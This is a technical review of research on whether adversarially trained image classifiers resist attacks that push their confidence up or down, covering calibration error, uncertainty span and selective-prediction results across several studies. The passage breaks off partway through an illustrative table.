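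Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the robust ones on clean CIFAR-10 images. The first figure is too high to be an ordinary ECE. An ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the gap between mean confidence and 1, so a model with 93 percent accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of at most 0.12. Their definition includes an adjustable exponent, which may explain the high figure. They conclude, more cautiously than their figures suggest, that adversarially trained models are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated on clean images.

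All the attacks in that study aimed to change the label, so the results show how confident a robust model is before a confidence attack, but not how far such an attack could move its confidence. The benefit may also not extend to unfamiliar attacks. Under PGD, the robust models' confidence helped to identify wrong answers, while the ordinary models' confidence did not. Under Square Attack, the two groups detected errors about equally well. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust models had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in their training.

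### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda and colleagues explain the low confidence with a two-class model. Suppose inputs with the same features $x$ belong to class A with probability $z$ and class B with probability $1-z$. For example, of 100 equally blurred X-rays, 90 might be "normal" and 10 "infection". Suppose also that the training set is large enough for the classifier to learn these proportions exactly. This assumption removes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and leaves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a handwritten "5" that could equally be an "S".

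Let α be the probability the classifier assigns to A. Its average cross-entropy on these inputs under standard training is

$$-z \log \alpha - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha),$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = z$. Standard training therefore converges to the true probability, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

In adversarial training, the attacker knows the label and lowers the probability of that class. Let the attack strength β be the amount of probability the attacker can move.

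1. If the label is A, the attacker lowers the probability of A from α to $\alpha - \beta$.
2. If the label is B, the attacker lowers the probability of B from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta$.
3. The average loss is now $-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$.
4. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives $\dfrac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta} = \dfrac{z}{\alpha-\beta}$.
5. Solving for α gives

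$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the classifier converges to $\alpha = 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, and its entropy on the clean input rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. α falls because 10 percent of the inputs have label B. If α stayed at 0.90, the attacker could lower B's probability on those inputs from 0.10 to zero, making the loss infinite. With α at 0.82, B still has a probability of 0.08 after the attack.

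The formula always moves the prediction towards one half, and moves it further when the attacker is stronger. At $\beta = 0.5$ the classifier gives both classes equal probability for every $z$. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training never gives a clean input lower entropy than standard training would.

The proof simplifies by using one value of β for both labels, the larger of the two attack strengths. Without that step, if the attacker can lower A's probability by $\beta_A$ and B's by $\beta_B$, the same calculation gives

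$$\alpha = z + (1-z)\beta_A - z\beta_B.$$

For $z = 0.9$, the classifier's confidence is still below the true probability unless $\beta_A$ is at least nine times $\beta_B$. The simplification therefore changes the size of the effect but rarely its direction.

### From lower confidence to protection

Ledda and colleagues use the decision boundary to infer that adversarial training protects against underconfidence attacks. With two classes, entropy is highest at the boundary, where each class has probability one half. If adversarial training reduces the number of images an attacker can push across the boundary, it also reduces the number whose entropy the attacker can raise to the maximum.

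They give a different reason for overconfidence attacks, because the regions of lowest entropy are far from the boundary and resistance to label changes doesn't keep an attacker out of them. Adversarially trained models start with higher entropy, so an attacker has to lower it further to reach a given target. They state this conclusion more cautiously, writing that the theorem suggests greater robustness.

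Both inferences have gaps. The derivation takes β as given, but β is how far the attacker can move the probability, which is what matters in an attack on confidence. The theorem shows how a classifier adapts to an attacker of a given strength, not that adversarial training makes the attacker weaker. In the example, the attacker can move the adversarially trained classifier's probability for A anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. If the attacker were equally strong against the standard classifier, the range would be 0.80 to 1.00. Both ranges are 0.20 wide, so the lower starting confidence doesn't limit how much the attacker can change confidence.

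Adversarial training narrows the range of entropy in this example. The adversarially trained classifier's entropy can vary between 0.28 and 0.59 nats, compared with 0 to 0.50 for the standard classifier. The entropy curve is flatter near a probability of one half, so the same change in probability has less effect on entropy there. This would somewhat help a system that defers when entropy is high, but not one that uses a confidence threshold.

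An overconfidence attack can still raise the adversarially trained classifier's confidence from 0.82 to 0.92, above the hospital's threshold of 0.90. If the classifier's low confidence sends too many clean images to the radiologist, the hospital may also lower its threshold. That would cancel the extra increase in confidence the attacker needed.

The boundary argument is weak even for two classes, because entropy is already near its maximum well before the label changes. At a probability of 0.60, it is 0.67 nats out of a possible 0.69. With more classes, entropy can be close to its maximum even when the label is not close to changing. If a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08, the correct class leads by 0.20, but the entropy is 2.17 nats out of a possible 2.30. An attacker could therefore raise a model's uncertainty almost to the limit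 even if every label stays correct under attack.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches its theoretical equilibrium. They describe the theory as a guide for research rather than an ultimate theory. Any claim about realistic classifiers therefore depends on their experiments.

### Measuring how far an attacker can move uncertainty

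Instead of testing each form of confidence attack separately, Ledda and colleagues measure the full range of entropy an attacker can reach on each image, which they call the uncertainty span:

$$\text{span}(x) = H\big(p(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(p(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big).$$

Here $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the permitted change that gives the highest entropy and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ the one that gives the lowest. If an attacker can raise an image's entropy to 1.2 nats and lower it to 0.3, the image's span is 0.9 nats. The mean span over a set of images summarises a model's exposure, and would be zero for a model whose entropy the attacker cannot change.

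They searched for both ends of the span with PGD, using a separate loss for each. (A formula in the preprint swaps the names of the two attacks, but the losses make clear which is which.)

- The overconfidence attack minimises $-\log p_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the label predicted for the clean image. This raises the probability of that label towards 1.
- The underconfidence attack minimises $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x+\delta)$, the cross-entropy between the prediction and an even split over all $K$ classes.

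The experiment covered 23 classifiers from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. Ledda and colleagues attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset, with 150 PGD steps per image. They used RobustBench's $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and report that the attack losses converged.

Two features of the underconfidence attack affect how to read the results, in opposite directions. First, its loss doesn't require the label to stay the same, so the measured span may include changes that a true confidence attack could not use, and could therefore overstate the danger.

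The loss is also only a stand-in for entropy, so the measured span could be too small. It strongly penalises any class with a probability near zero, even when raising that probability adds little entropy. For example, the three-class prediction (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has higher entropy than (0.86, 0.07, 0.07), at 0.74 nats against 0.50. But its loss is also higher, at 2.00 against 1.82, so minimising the loss favours the second prediction. An attack that maximised entropy directly might find a wider span. Ledda and colleagues say that their attack setup isn't exhaustive and that their ranking of models is only a rough guide.

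### The spans of adversarially trained classifiers

The mean spans on CIFAR-10 ran from 0.335 to 0.920 nats, about 15 to 40 percent of the maximum entropy of 2.30. This excludes one model with a span of 0.149, whose result Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its architecture can mislead gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet the spans ran from 1.35 to 2.27 nats, about 20 to 33 percent of the maximum of 6.91. An attacker could therefore change every model's uncertainty, but on average only across part of the possible range.

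A moderate mean span can hide large differences between images. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, most clean images had an entropy near 0.1 nats. Under the underconfidence attack, some images stayed near that value while others rose to about 1.6 nats, the entropy of an even split between five classes.

Ledda and colleagues see a slight correlation between robust accuracy and narrow spans, with some outliers, and their published figures support this. For the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a narrow span is about 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The model with the narrowest span labels only 52.5 percent of images correctly under attack, while the model with the widest span labels 63.9 percent correctly. Of these two, the model with higher robust accuracy is the worse choice for stable uncertainty.

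Most of the 23 models also go beyond standard adversarial training by adding augmented or synthetic images, averaging the weights from different points in training, or changing the architecture. Only two use adversarial training on the original training set alone, and both come from a software library by Engstrom and others. The CIFAR-10 version has the second-widest span among the 14 reliable models, and the ImageNet version has the widest of the eight ImageNet models. This is weak evidence, from only two models, that some of the protection in the better models comes from these additions.

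### Signed calibration error

The ordinary ECE shows how large a model's calibration error is but not its direction. Ledda and colleagues therefore remove the absolute value and keep the sign:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big).$$

A positive value means the model is underconfident, and a negative value means it is overconfident. Their text and results follow this convention, although their printed formula reverses the subtraction. They also use the midpoint of each bin instead of its mean confidence, which makes little difference when the bins are narrow.

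Keeping the sign lets errors in different bins cancel, so the signed ECE may be near zero even when there are large errors in opposite directions. The sum equals the model's accuracy minus its mean confidence, however the predictions are binned. Pavlovic's nine predictions have an ECE of about 0.10 but a signed ECE of −0.05.

The table shows six of the classifiers. It uses RobustBench's label for each one, which is the first author of the model's paper.

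| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Signed ECE, clean | Under underconfidence attack | Under overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli (2022 version) | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Peng | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Engstrom | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
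| Xu | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Liu (ConvNeXt-L) | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Engstrom | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 models had a positive signed ECE, and the other two were at −0.01. This agrees with the two-class theory's prediction. Under the overconfidence attack, only five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models had a negative signed ECE. Ledda and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarially trained models are naturally robust against overconfidence attacks.

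That standard favours models that start very underconfident. The Addepalli model is right about 86 percent of the time, so a signed ECE of 0.39 implies a mean confidence of about 0.47. The overconfidence attack raises this by 10 points, to about 0.57, but the model remains underconfident and its calibration improves. With a threshold of 0.90, a model like this would defer most clean images, which would make it much less useful despite its resistance to overconfidence attacks.

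The Engstrom ImageNet model starts much closer to calibrated, with a signed ECE of 0.06. The attacks move it to 0.20 in one direction and −0.20 in the other. The model labels about 63 percent of clean images correctly, so its mean confidence rises from about 0.57 to 0.83 under the overconfidence attack. Mean confidence under the underconfidence attack can't be reliably calculated this way, because that attack may also have lowered the accuracy. Adversarial training did not prevent the attacks from making this model's confidence misleading in either direction.

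A low starting confidence also doesn't reliably produce a narrow span. In the table, the Xu model is more underconfident on clean images than the Engstrom CIFAR-10 model (0.15 against 0.09), but its span is wider. The theory's explanation for resistance to overconfidence attacks therefore doesn't fully account for the measured spans.

### Images from unfamiliar classes

A system may also use uncertainty to reject images that belong to none of its classes. An overconfidence attack could make the system accept such an image. Ledda and colleagues tested this on six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, each a WideResNet (a wider ResNet). They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers and attacked only the outliers. In one test, the outliers came from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. In the other, they were handwritten digits from MNIST. The caption of the results table calls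 these underconfidence attacks, but the description of the experiment and the direction of the results both fit overconfidence attacks.

Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar image. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the outliers usually have lower entropy than the real CIFAR-10 images.

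| Model group | Outliers | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | CIFAR-100 classes | 0.840 | 0.587 | 0.348 |
| Other five models | CIFAR-100 classes | 0.816–0.836 | 0.741–0.767 | 0.642–0.676 |
| Xu | Handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| Other five models | Handwritten digits | 0.602–0.777 | 0.572–0.762 | 0.541–0.745 |

The attack weakened the separation between familiar images and outliers in five of the six models without destroying it. The sixth, the Xu model, had the best AUROC on clean images, but under attack it fell to 0.348 on the CIFAR-100 classes. With that score, the model is more certain about an attacked outlier than about a familiar image roughly two times in three. A developer who compared the models only on clean images would have picked the one that failed worst under attack. The Xu model also had the widest uncertainty span, which was a warning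 sign.

The attack affected the digits less, but five of the six models already separated them less well than the CIFAR-100 images before the attack. Ledda and colleagues suggest that this is because entropy is an aleatoric measure. It reflects how the model divides its probability between known classes, and it may miss that an image resembles none of them. They tested no measure of epistemic uncertainty because the available robust models do not provide one, a limitation they acknowledge.

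### The missing comparison with undefended classifiers

None of the 23 classifiers in the main experiment was undefended, so the spans show how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of adversarially trained classifiers, but not how much adversarial training reduced that range. A mean span of 0.9 nats would be strong evidence of protection if an undefended model of the same architecture had a span of 2 nats, but no evidence if its span were also 0.9.

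Ledda and colleagues write that, for unfamiliar classes, the attacks did not cause the "complete break" in robust models that they cause in undefended ones. For the undefended models, they cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023). It tested attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that estimate uncertainty by combining several predictions. Some ran one network many times while randomly switching off parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout), and others averaged five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). As the attack budget grew, the attacks made these systems start rejecting familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

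That study differs from the later one in almost every part of its design. It used 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 images, while the later study used 8,000 familiar images and 800 outliers. It scored the systems by how their accuracy changed as they rejected more images, and reported no AUROC. It tested only overconfidence attacks, and listed adversarial training as a defence to investigate in future. Together, the two studies make it plausible that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar images, but they can't show by how much. The reversal in the Xu model also shows that "no complete break" doesn't hold for every robust classifier.

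The missing baseline would be fairly easy to supply. Grabinski and colleagues have released the ordinary counterparts of their 71 robust models, so other researchers could run the same span attacks on both models in each pair.

Only the segmentation test in the published version directly compares a robust and an ordinary model under one protocol. Ledda and colleagues attacked both models on Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes including the background. They used a budget of 8/255 and 100 PGD steps, and averaged the entropy over all pixels in each image. Their overconfidence attack combined two objectives. One raises the probability of each pixel's predicted class, and the other pushes every pixel towards a single class, usually the most common one in the image. They needed both because the second objective sometimes failed to change the robust model's labels and raised its uncertainty instead.

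The mean span was 2.64 nats for the ordinary model and 0.25 for the robust one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The overconfidence attack reduced the ordinary model's uncertainty to about zero, and the underconfidence attack raised it above 2.5 nats on almost all images. The tenfold difference in span is the paper's strongest result in favour of adversarial training. But the ordinary model is an older fully convolutional network, while the robust one uses the newer ConvNeXt design. With only one model of each kind, the test can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

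Ledda and colleagues also found images on which the underconfidence attack raised the robust segmentation model's uncertainty without changing its predicted labels.

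## What is the evidence that adversarial training leaves confidence exposed?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim against adversarial training. They report that models trained to resist misclassification remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from one adversarially trained network. Two later studies compared adversarially trained models with undefended ones under related attacks.

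Adversarial training can reduce the damage from attacks on confidence and still leave a model exposed. Suppose an attack lowers an undefended model's confidence in an image from 0.95 to 0.40, and an adversarially trained model's from 0.85 to 0.60. A system that defers images below a confidence threshold of 0.70 would defer this one in both cases, but training has cut the drop from 0.55 to 0.25. To show that adversarial training has no benefit, a study has to run the same attack on a comparable undefended model and find about the same damage. Most of the evidence below supports the claim that a weakness remains, but much less of it supports the claim that training has no benefit.

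### Doubt between two classes, or among all of them

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues introduce two underconfidence attacks. One makes the model give two classes similar probabilities. The other, ConfSmooth, spreads the probability over all the classes. The table shows what each attack would do to an invented ten-class prediction if it succeeded completely.

| Prediction | Top class | Runner-up | Each of the other eight | Entropy (nats) |
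|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| Two classes tied | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.77 |
| All classes tied | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

A real attack has to stop just short of these ties. Either attack would lower the model's confidence on the image below a threshold of 0.90, but only ConfSmooth would raise the entropy above a threshold of 1 nat.

The class-pair attack needs a smaller change to the logits than ConfSmooth does. In this example, the top class's logit is about 3.5 above the runner-up's and 5.9 above each of the others. A tie between two classes requires closing only the gap of 3.5, while a tie among all ten requires closing nine gaps at once. ConfSmooth can push confidence much lower, but a small perturbation budget may not allow that.

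If the top class is the true one, adversarial training also penalises a tie among all ten classes more than a tie between two, with a cross-entropy of 2.30 compared with 0.70. A model with a worst-case loss of 1.5 on this image would give the true class a probability of at least 0.22, which rules out the ten-way tie but permits the two-way tie. Training could therefore stop ConfSmooth from reaching its target while the class-pair attack succeeds.

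Both ideas resemble earlier work. Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack also ends in a two-way tie. Ledda and colleagues pushed predictions towards an even split, as ConfSmooth does, but did not try a class-pair objective on their 23 robust classifiers. An attack that works well against one model may work badly against another, so testing with only one objective can make a model look safer than it is.

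### What the 14-of-15 result measures

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested six architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on seven datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), small and large photographs (CIFAR and ImageNet), radar images (MSTAR) and medical images. They tested 15 of the 42 possible combinations of dataset and architecture, and report that their attack beat the previous best in 14 of those 15, often by a wide margin.

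The 14-of-15 figure compares one attack with another. It is evidence that earlier attacks missed harmful changes, so earlier tests may have overstated how well models' confidence withstands attack. But it doesn't compare defended models with undefended ones, and a new attack could be stronger than the old one against every model while still doing far less damage to adversarially trained ones.

The paper's abstract states as a general finding that adversarially trained models are vulnerable to attacks on confidence. It gives no separate figures for AT, TRADES and RobustAugMix, and no undefended baseline, so it supports the claim that a weakness remains but doesn't establish how much protection each method adds. The abstract also reports that Underconfidence Adversarial Training, a defence built on the new attacks, was the most robust against all underconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10. This implies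 that the other defences tested left room for improvement, but they could still have been much better than no defence.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) also suggests that adversarial training leaves confidence exposed. It combines ordinary adversarial training with training on examples generated to reveal underconfidence, and reports that the resulting model is both robust and well calibrated.

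### An attack that almost completely reverses the ranking

In the supplement to their paper, Galil and El-Yaniv ran their attack on the ranking of right and wrong answers against two versions of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, that classify ImageNet photographs. One version had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. They conclude that standard adversarial training did not significantly improve robustness to the attack.

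Their main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one accepts predictions from most to least confident and records the error rate among the accepted ones at each point. The AURC is the average of those error rates. Galil and El-Yaniv's figures are consistent with multiplying this average by 1,000. A low value means the wrong answers come late in the order.

Two reference points help in reading the results. Let $e$ be the model's overall error rate. If confidence carries no information, the accepted predictions have an error rate of about $e$ at every point, so the AURC is $e$. If every wrong answer ranks above every right one, the error rate is 1 until coverage reaches $e$, and at any later coverage $c$ it is $e/c$. Averaging over all coverages gives the highest value an attacker could produce without changing a label:

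$$\text{AURC}_{\max} = e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right).$$

The ordinary network has an error rate of 22.3 percent and the adversarially trained one 23.4 percent. The last two rows of the table use those rates.

| Setting | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
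| Black-box | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Uninformative confidence | – | 223 | 234 |
| Complete reversal | – | 558 | 574 |

The white-box result at ε = 0.005 is weak evidence that adversarial training has no benefit, even though the adversarially trained network has a slightly higher (worse) AURC. The attack reverses the confidence ranking almost completely in both networks, which puts each at about 99 percent of the maximum AURC for its error rate, so the AURC can't measure a difference between them. The adversarially trained network scores higher only because it makes more errors, which raises its maximum.

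Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion fits their results at the largest budget in each setting, but adversarial training helped substantially at smaller budgets. With white-box access and ε = 0.0005, the attack raised the ordinary network's AURC by 222 and the adversarially trained network's by 71. The ordinary network's confidence then ranked its answers worse than chance, while the other network's still ranked them better than chance. In the black-box setting at ε = 0.005, adversarial training cut the rise in AURC from 116 to 54.

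The large white-box gain has little practical value because saving the image in an ordinary file format would round away changes of 0.0005. The black-box gain with changes of 0.005 is more relevant, but it almost disappears at 0.05.

Adversarial training helped at ε = 0.0005, but averaging several ordinary networks helped about as much. With white-box access at that budget, the attack raised AURC by 199 for a single ResNet-50 and by 71 for an average of ten.

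Resistance to label changes may have helped the attacker at the largest white-box budget. The attack halves its step whenever the label flips, so it can keep larger steps on a network whose labels are more stable. At ε = 0.005, it could use an average step of 0.0032 on the adversarially trained network and 0.0026 on the ordinary one.

The network is also an unusual example of adversarial training because it was trained with AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues designed to improve the recognition of ordinary images. AdvProp keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images, and normally uses only the clean-image statistics after training. The network's failure at ε = 0.005 is therefore weak evidence about networks trained with AT or TRADES at 4/255, a budget about three times as large.

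Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training fails to protect confidence because it concentrates on examples with a very high loss or a changed label, which require a relatively large ε. They propose training with their own attack or with several smaller budgets. Their explanation can hold only if the model's worst-case loss stays high. The larger budget includes every small change, so a low worst-case loss would protect the true class against small changes too.

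### Higher robust accuracy with a worse ranking

An ordinary misclassification attack can also stop a model's confidence from ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares many adversarial training methods using the same architectures, image augmentations and attacks, and scores how well each model would work with selective prediction. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the confidence ranking worse.

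A model with higher robust accuracy can be far worse to rely on if its confidence is uninformative. Suppose two models each classify 100 attacked images, and a system accepts each model's 50 most confident predictions. The first model labels 50 images correctly, and 45 of those are among the accepted predictions, so the system accepts five errors. The second labels 56 correctly, but its confidence is unrelated to whether its labels are correct, so the system accepts about 22 errors.

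The benchmark paper's explanation is that the training objective addresses label accuracy under attack and doesn't explicitly require the model to be uncertain when it is wrong. The finding is a reason not to use robust accuracy to choose a model for selective prediction. It is only indirect evidence about confidence attacks, because the benchmark's attacks are designed to change the label. Under such an attack, the confidence ranking can get worse because the model makes new errors with high confidence, even if no attacker could change its confidence much on the images it still labels correctly.

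The comparison is also between adversarial training methods, so one that ranks its errors worse than another may still rank them better than an undefended model under the same attack.

### Calibration under the maximum miscalibration attack

Obadinma and colleagues compared many existing defences, but only under the maximum miscalibration attack. That attack moves confidence in both directions, so the results don't show how well each defence protects against underconfidence and overconfidence attacks separately. The table gives the ECE of undefended networks and of networks trained with PGD-based adversarial training. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

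| Network | Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | AT, attacked | Reduction from AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | Caltech-101 | 0.035 | 0.397 | 0.079 | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | GTSRB | 0.019 | 0.419 | 0.160 | 62% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 0.064 | 0.616 | 0.519 | 16% |
| Vision transformer | Caltech-101 | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 45% |
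| Vision transformer | GTSRB | 0.040 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 38% |

AT lowered the attacked ECE in all six cases, which contradicts the claim that it gives no benefit. But the models were still vulnerable, severely so on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet's ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.431 under attack. AT had also reduced that ResNet's accuracy from 88.1 to 79.0 percent.

The lower accuracy of the ResNet with AT doesn't explain its lower ECE. Suppose an attack pushes every right answer to a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong answer to 1. With accuracy $q$, the ECE is then $0.5q + (1-q)$, or 0.56 for the undefended ResNet and 0.61 for the one with AT. Lower accuracy should therefore have made the ECE slightly higher. The measured ECE is much lower, which suggests that the attacker could not move the network's confidence as far.

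Obadinma and colleagues also tested three of the top CIFAR-100 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all of them WideResNets.

| Leaderboard model | Accuracy | ECE, no attack | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |
| Rebuffi | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |
| Pang | 63.8% | 0.185 | 0.214 |

The attack raised the three defended models' ECE by only 0.02 to 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the undefended ResNet. It also did not give every wrong answer higher confidence than every right one. That would have made the ECE at least about as large as the error rate, which is between 0.31 and 0.38 for these models, and all three ECEs under attack were lower. The test was demanding in one respect, because the study's standard budget of 0.05 is more than 1.5 times the 8/255 at which the leaderboard ranks its CIFAR-100 models.

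Obadinma and colleagues still judge these models unsuitable where calibration matters, because their ECE is high even with no attacker present. That makes the models less useful, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that they resist attacks. The undefended ResNet, with an ECE of 0.052, would be better for a hospital that never faces an attack. A hospital that expects one might prefer a leaderboard model, even though its accuracy is about 20 points lower. The models also differ from the ResNet in architecture and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

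Good calibration on clean images did not by itself protect the model from the attack. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, lowered the undefended ResNet's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images to 0.034, but the attack raised it to 0.643. Calibration Attack Adversarial Training, which trains on confidence attacks instead of misclassification attacks, did worse than ordinary adversarial training on the ResNet for all three datasets.

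Two methods that adjust the outputs of a trained network did better than adversarial training on CIFAR-100. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the outputs to mislead an attacker who queries the model, held the ResNet's ECE under attack to 0.225. Compression Scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues propose, held it to 0.218 by mapping low confidences to higher ones. This mapping works when the model is usually right, because most predictions with artificially low confidence are then correct, but it also raises confidence in some of the model's mistakes.

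All these comparisons are based on the number of queries the attacker makes, as in the study's black-box tests with Square Attack. An attacker with access to gradients might do more damage to any of the networks, so the reductions in the table may not hold in a white-box setting.

### Worse than no defence on MNIST?

The strongest apparent case against adversarial training comes from *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), where an adversarially trained model performed worse than an undefended one under an attack on uncertainty. The models were Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value and average the predictions of several sampled networks. The adversarially trained model was trained on an even mix of clean images and images altered with a single PGD step.

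Their entropy attack used PGD to maximise predictive entropy within an $L_2$ budget of 2. The attack was allowed to change the predicted label, and accuracy fell for both models. They report accuracy and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average cross-entropy on the test images.

| Model on MNIST | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | NLL, clean | NLL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
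| AT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 2.82 | 3.24 |

Under attack, the AT model's NLL is 2.83 higher than the undefended model's. But it was already 2.70 higher on clean images, so the attack accounts for only about 5 percent of the gap. The attack raised the NLL by 0.42 for the AT model and by 0.29 for the undefended one. The AT model's NLL varies by about half a nat between test sets, so the difference between those rises could easily be noise. Accuracy fell by eight points with AT and by seven without, a difference that could also easily be noise.

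These results support the claim that adversarial training gave no measurable benefit against this attack. They don't show that it made the model more sensitive to the attack, because the adversarially trained model was already much worse before the attack began.

Something seems to have gone wrong in the model's training. Its NLL on clean images was 2.82, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.10. It labelled 87 percent of the images correctly, so it must have been extremely confident in its wrong answers. If the loss on its right answers was almost zero, the loss on the wrong ones averaged about 22 nats, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion for the true digit. By contrast, nearly all the robust models that Ledda and colleagues tested were underconfident on clean images.

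Arce and colleagues' variants support this reading. One differs from AT mainly in adding Gaussian noise to the images altered in a single step, and both train on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. The variant reached 0.96 accuracy on clean images and 0.93 under the entropy attack, which Arce and colleagues credit to the randomness in the simulated attacks. A fixed one-step attack may also be too narrow to train against, and the AT model kept only 14 percent of its labels under a 50-step PGD attack. This result shouldn't count as a test of Mądry and colleagues' version of AT, which uses several steps for each image.

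NLL is also a poor measure of an attack that raises entropy. If the attack had succeeded completely, every prediction would have been split evenly across the classes, and the AT model's NLL would have improved from 2.82 to 2.30 even though its confidence had become useless. Arce and colleagues don't report how much the attack changed each model's entropy, so we can't compare the two models' exposure.

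The same study contains results in favour of AT. Arce and colleagues ran the entropy attack on two regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number with a spread around it instead of a label. The models predicted wine quality in one task and the energy needs of buildings in the other. On the wine data, the undefended model and the one with AT had almost the same NLL without an attack (1.16 and 1.15). Under attack, the NLL rose to 185 without AT and 20 with it. On the energy data, the NLL under attack was 168 without AT and 15 with it.

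AT therefore removed about nine tenths of the damage on both regression tasks, but a model whose NLL rises from 1.15 to 20 under attack is still badly exposed. The best of Arce and colleagues' own methods kept the attacked NLL at 1.3 on the wine data, so the remaining damage was avoidable. Regression has no predicted label to hold fixed, so these tests only loosely resemble a confidence attack on a classifier.

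## Why do the studies reach different answers?

Ledda and colleagues recommend relying on existing adversarially trained models, while Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that such models remain vulnerable. A study's answer depends on its baseline, the direction of the attack, how it measures damage and how strong the attacker is. The table shows what five studies chose for each.

| Study | Compared with | Direction of attack | Main measure | Attacker's access |
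|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledda and colleagues, classifiers | Other adversarially trained models | Up and down, separately | Entropy span, signed ECE | White-box |
| Obadinma and colleagues, defence tests | Undefended networks | Down on right answers, up on wrong ones | ECE | Black-box |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | An undefended network | Down on right answers, up on wrong ones | AURC | Both |
| Arce and colleagues, MNIST | An undefended network | Entropy raised | NLL | White-box |
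| *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* | Other adversarially trained models | None (the attack targets the label) | AURC, AUROC | White-box |

### One attack, opposite verdicts

Suppose a hospital is choosing between an undefended and an adversarially trained version of its X-ray classifier. Both correctly label a healthy patient's X-ray "normal". To use illustrative numbers, an underconfidence attack lowers the undefended model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 and the adversarially trained model's from 0.62 to 0.45. The label never changes because "infection" and "mass" share the remaining probability equally.

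| Measure | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence | 0.29 | 0.17 | Adversarially trained |
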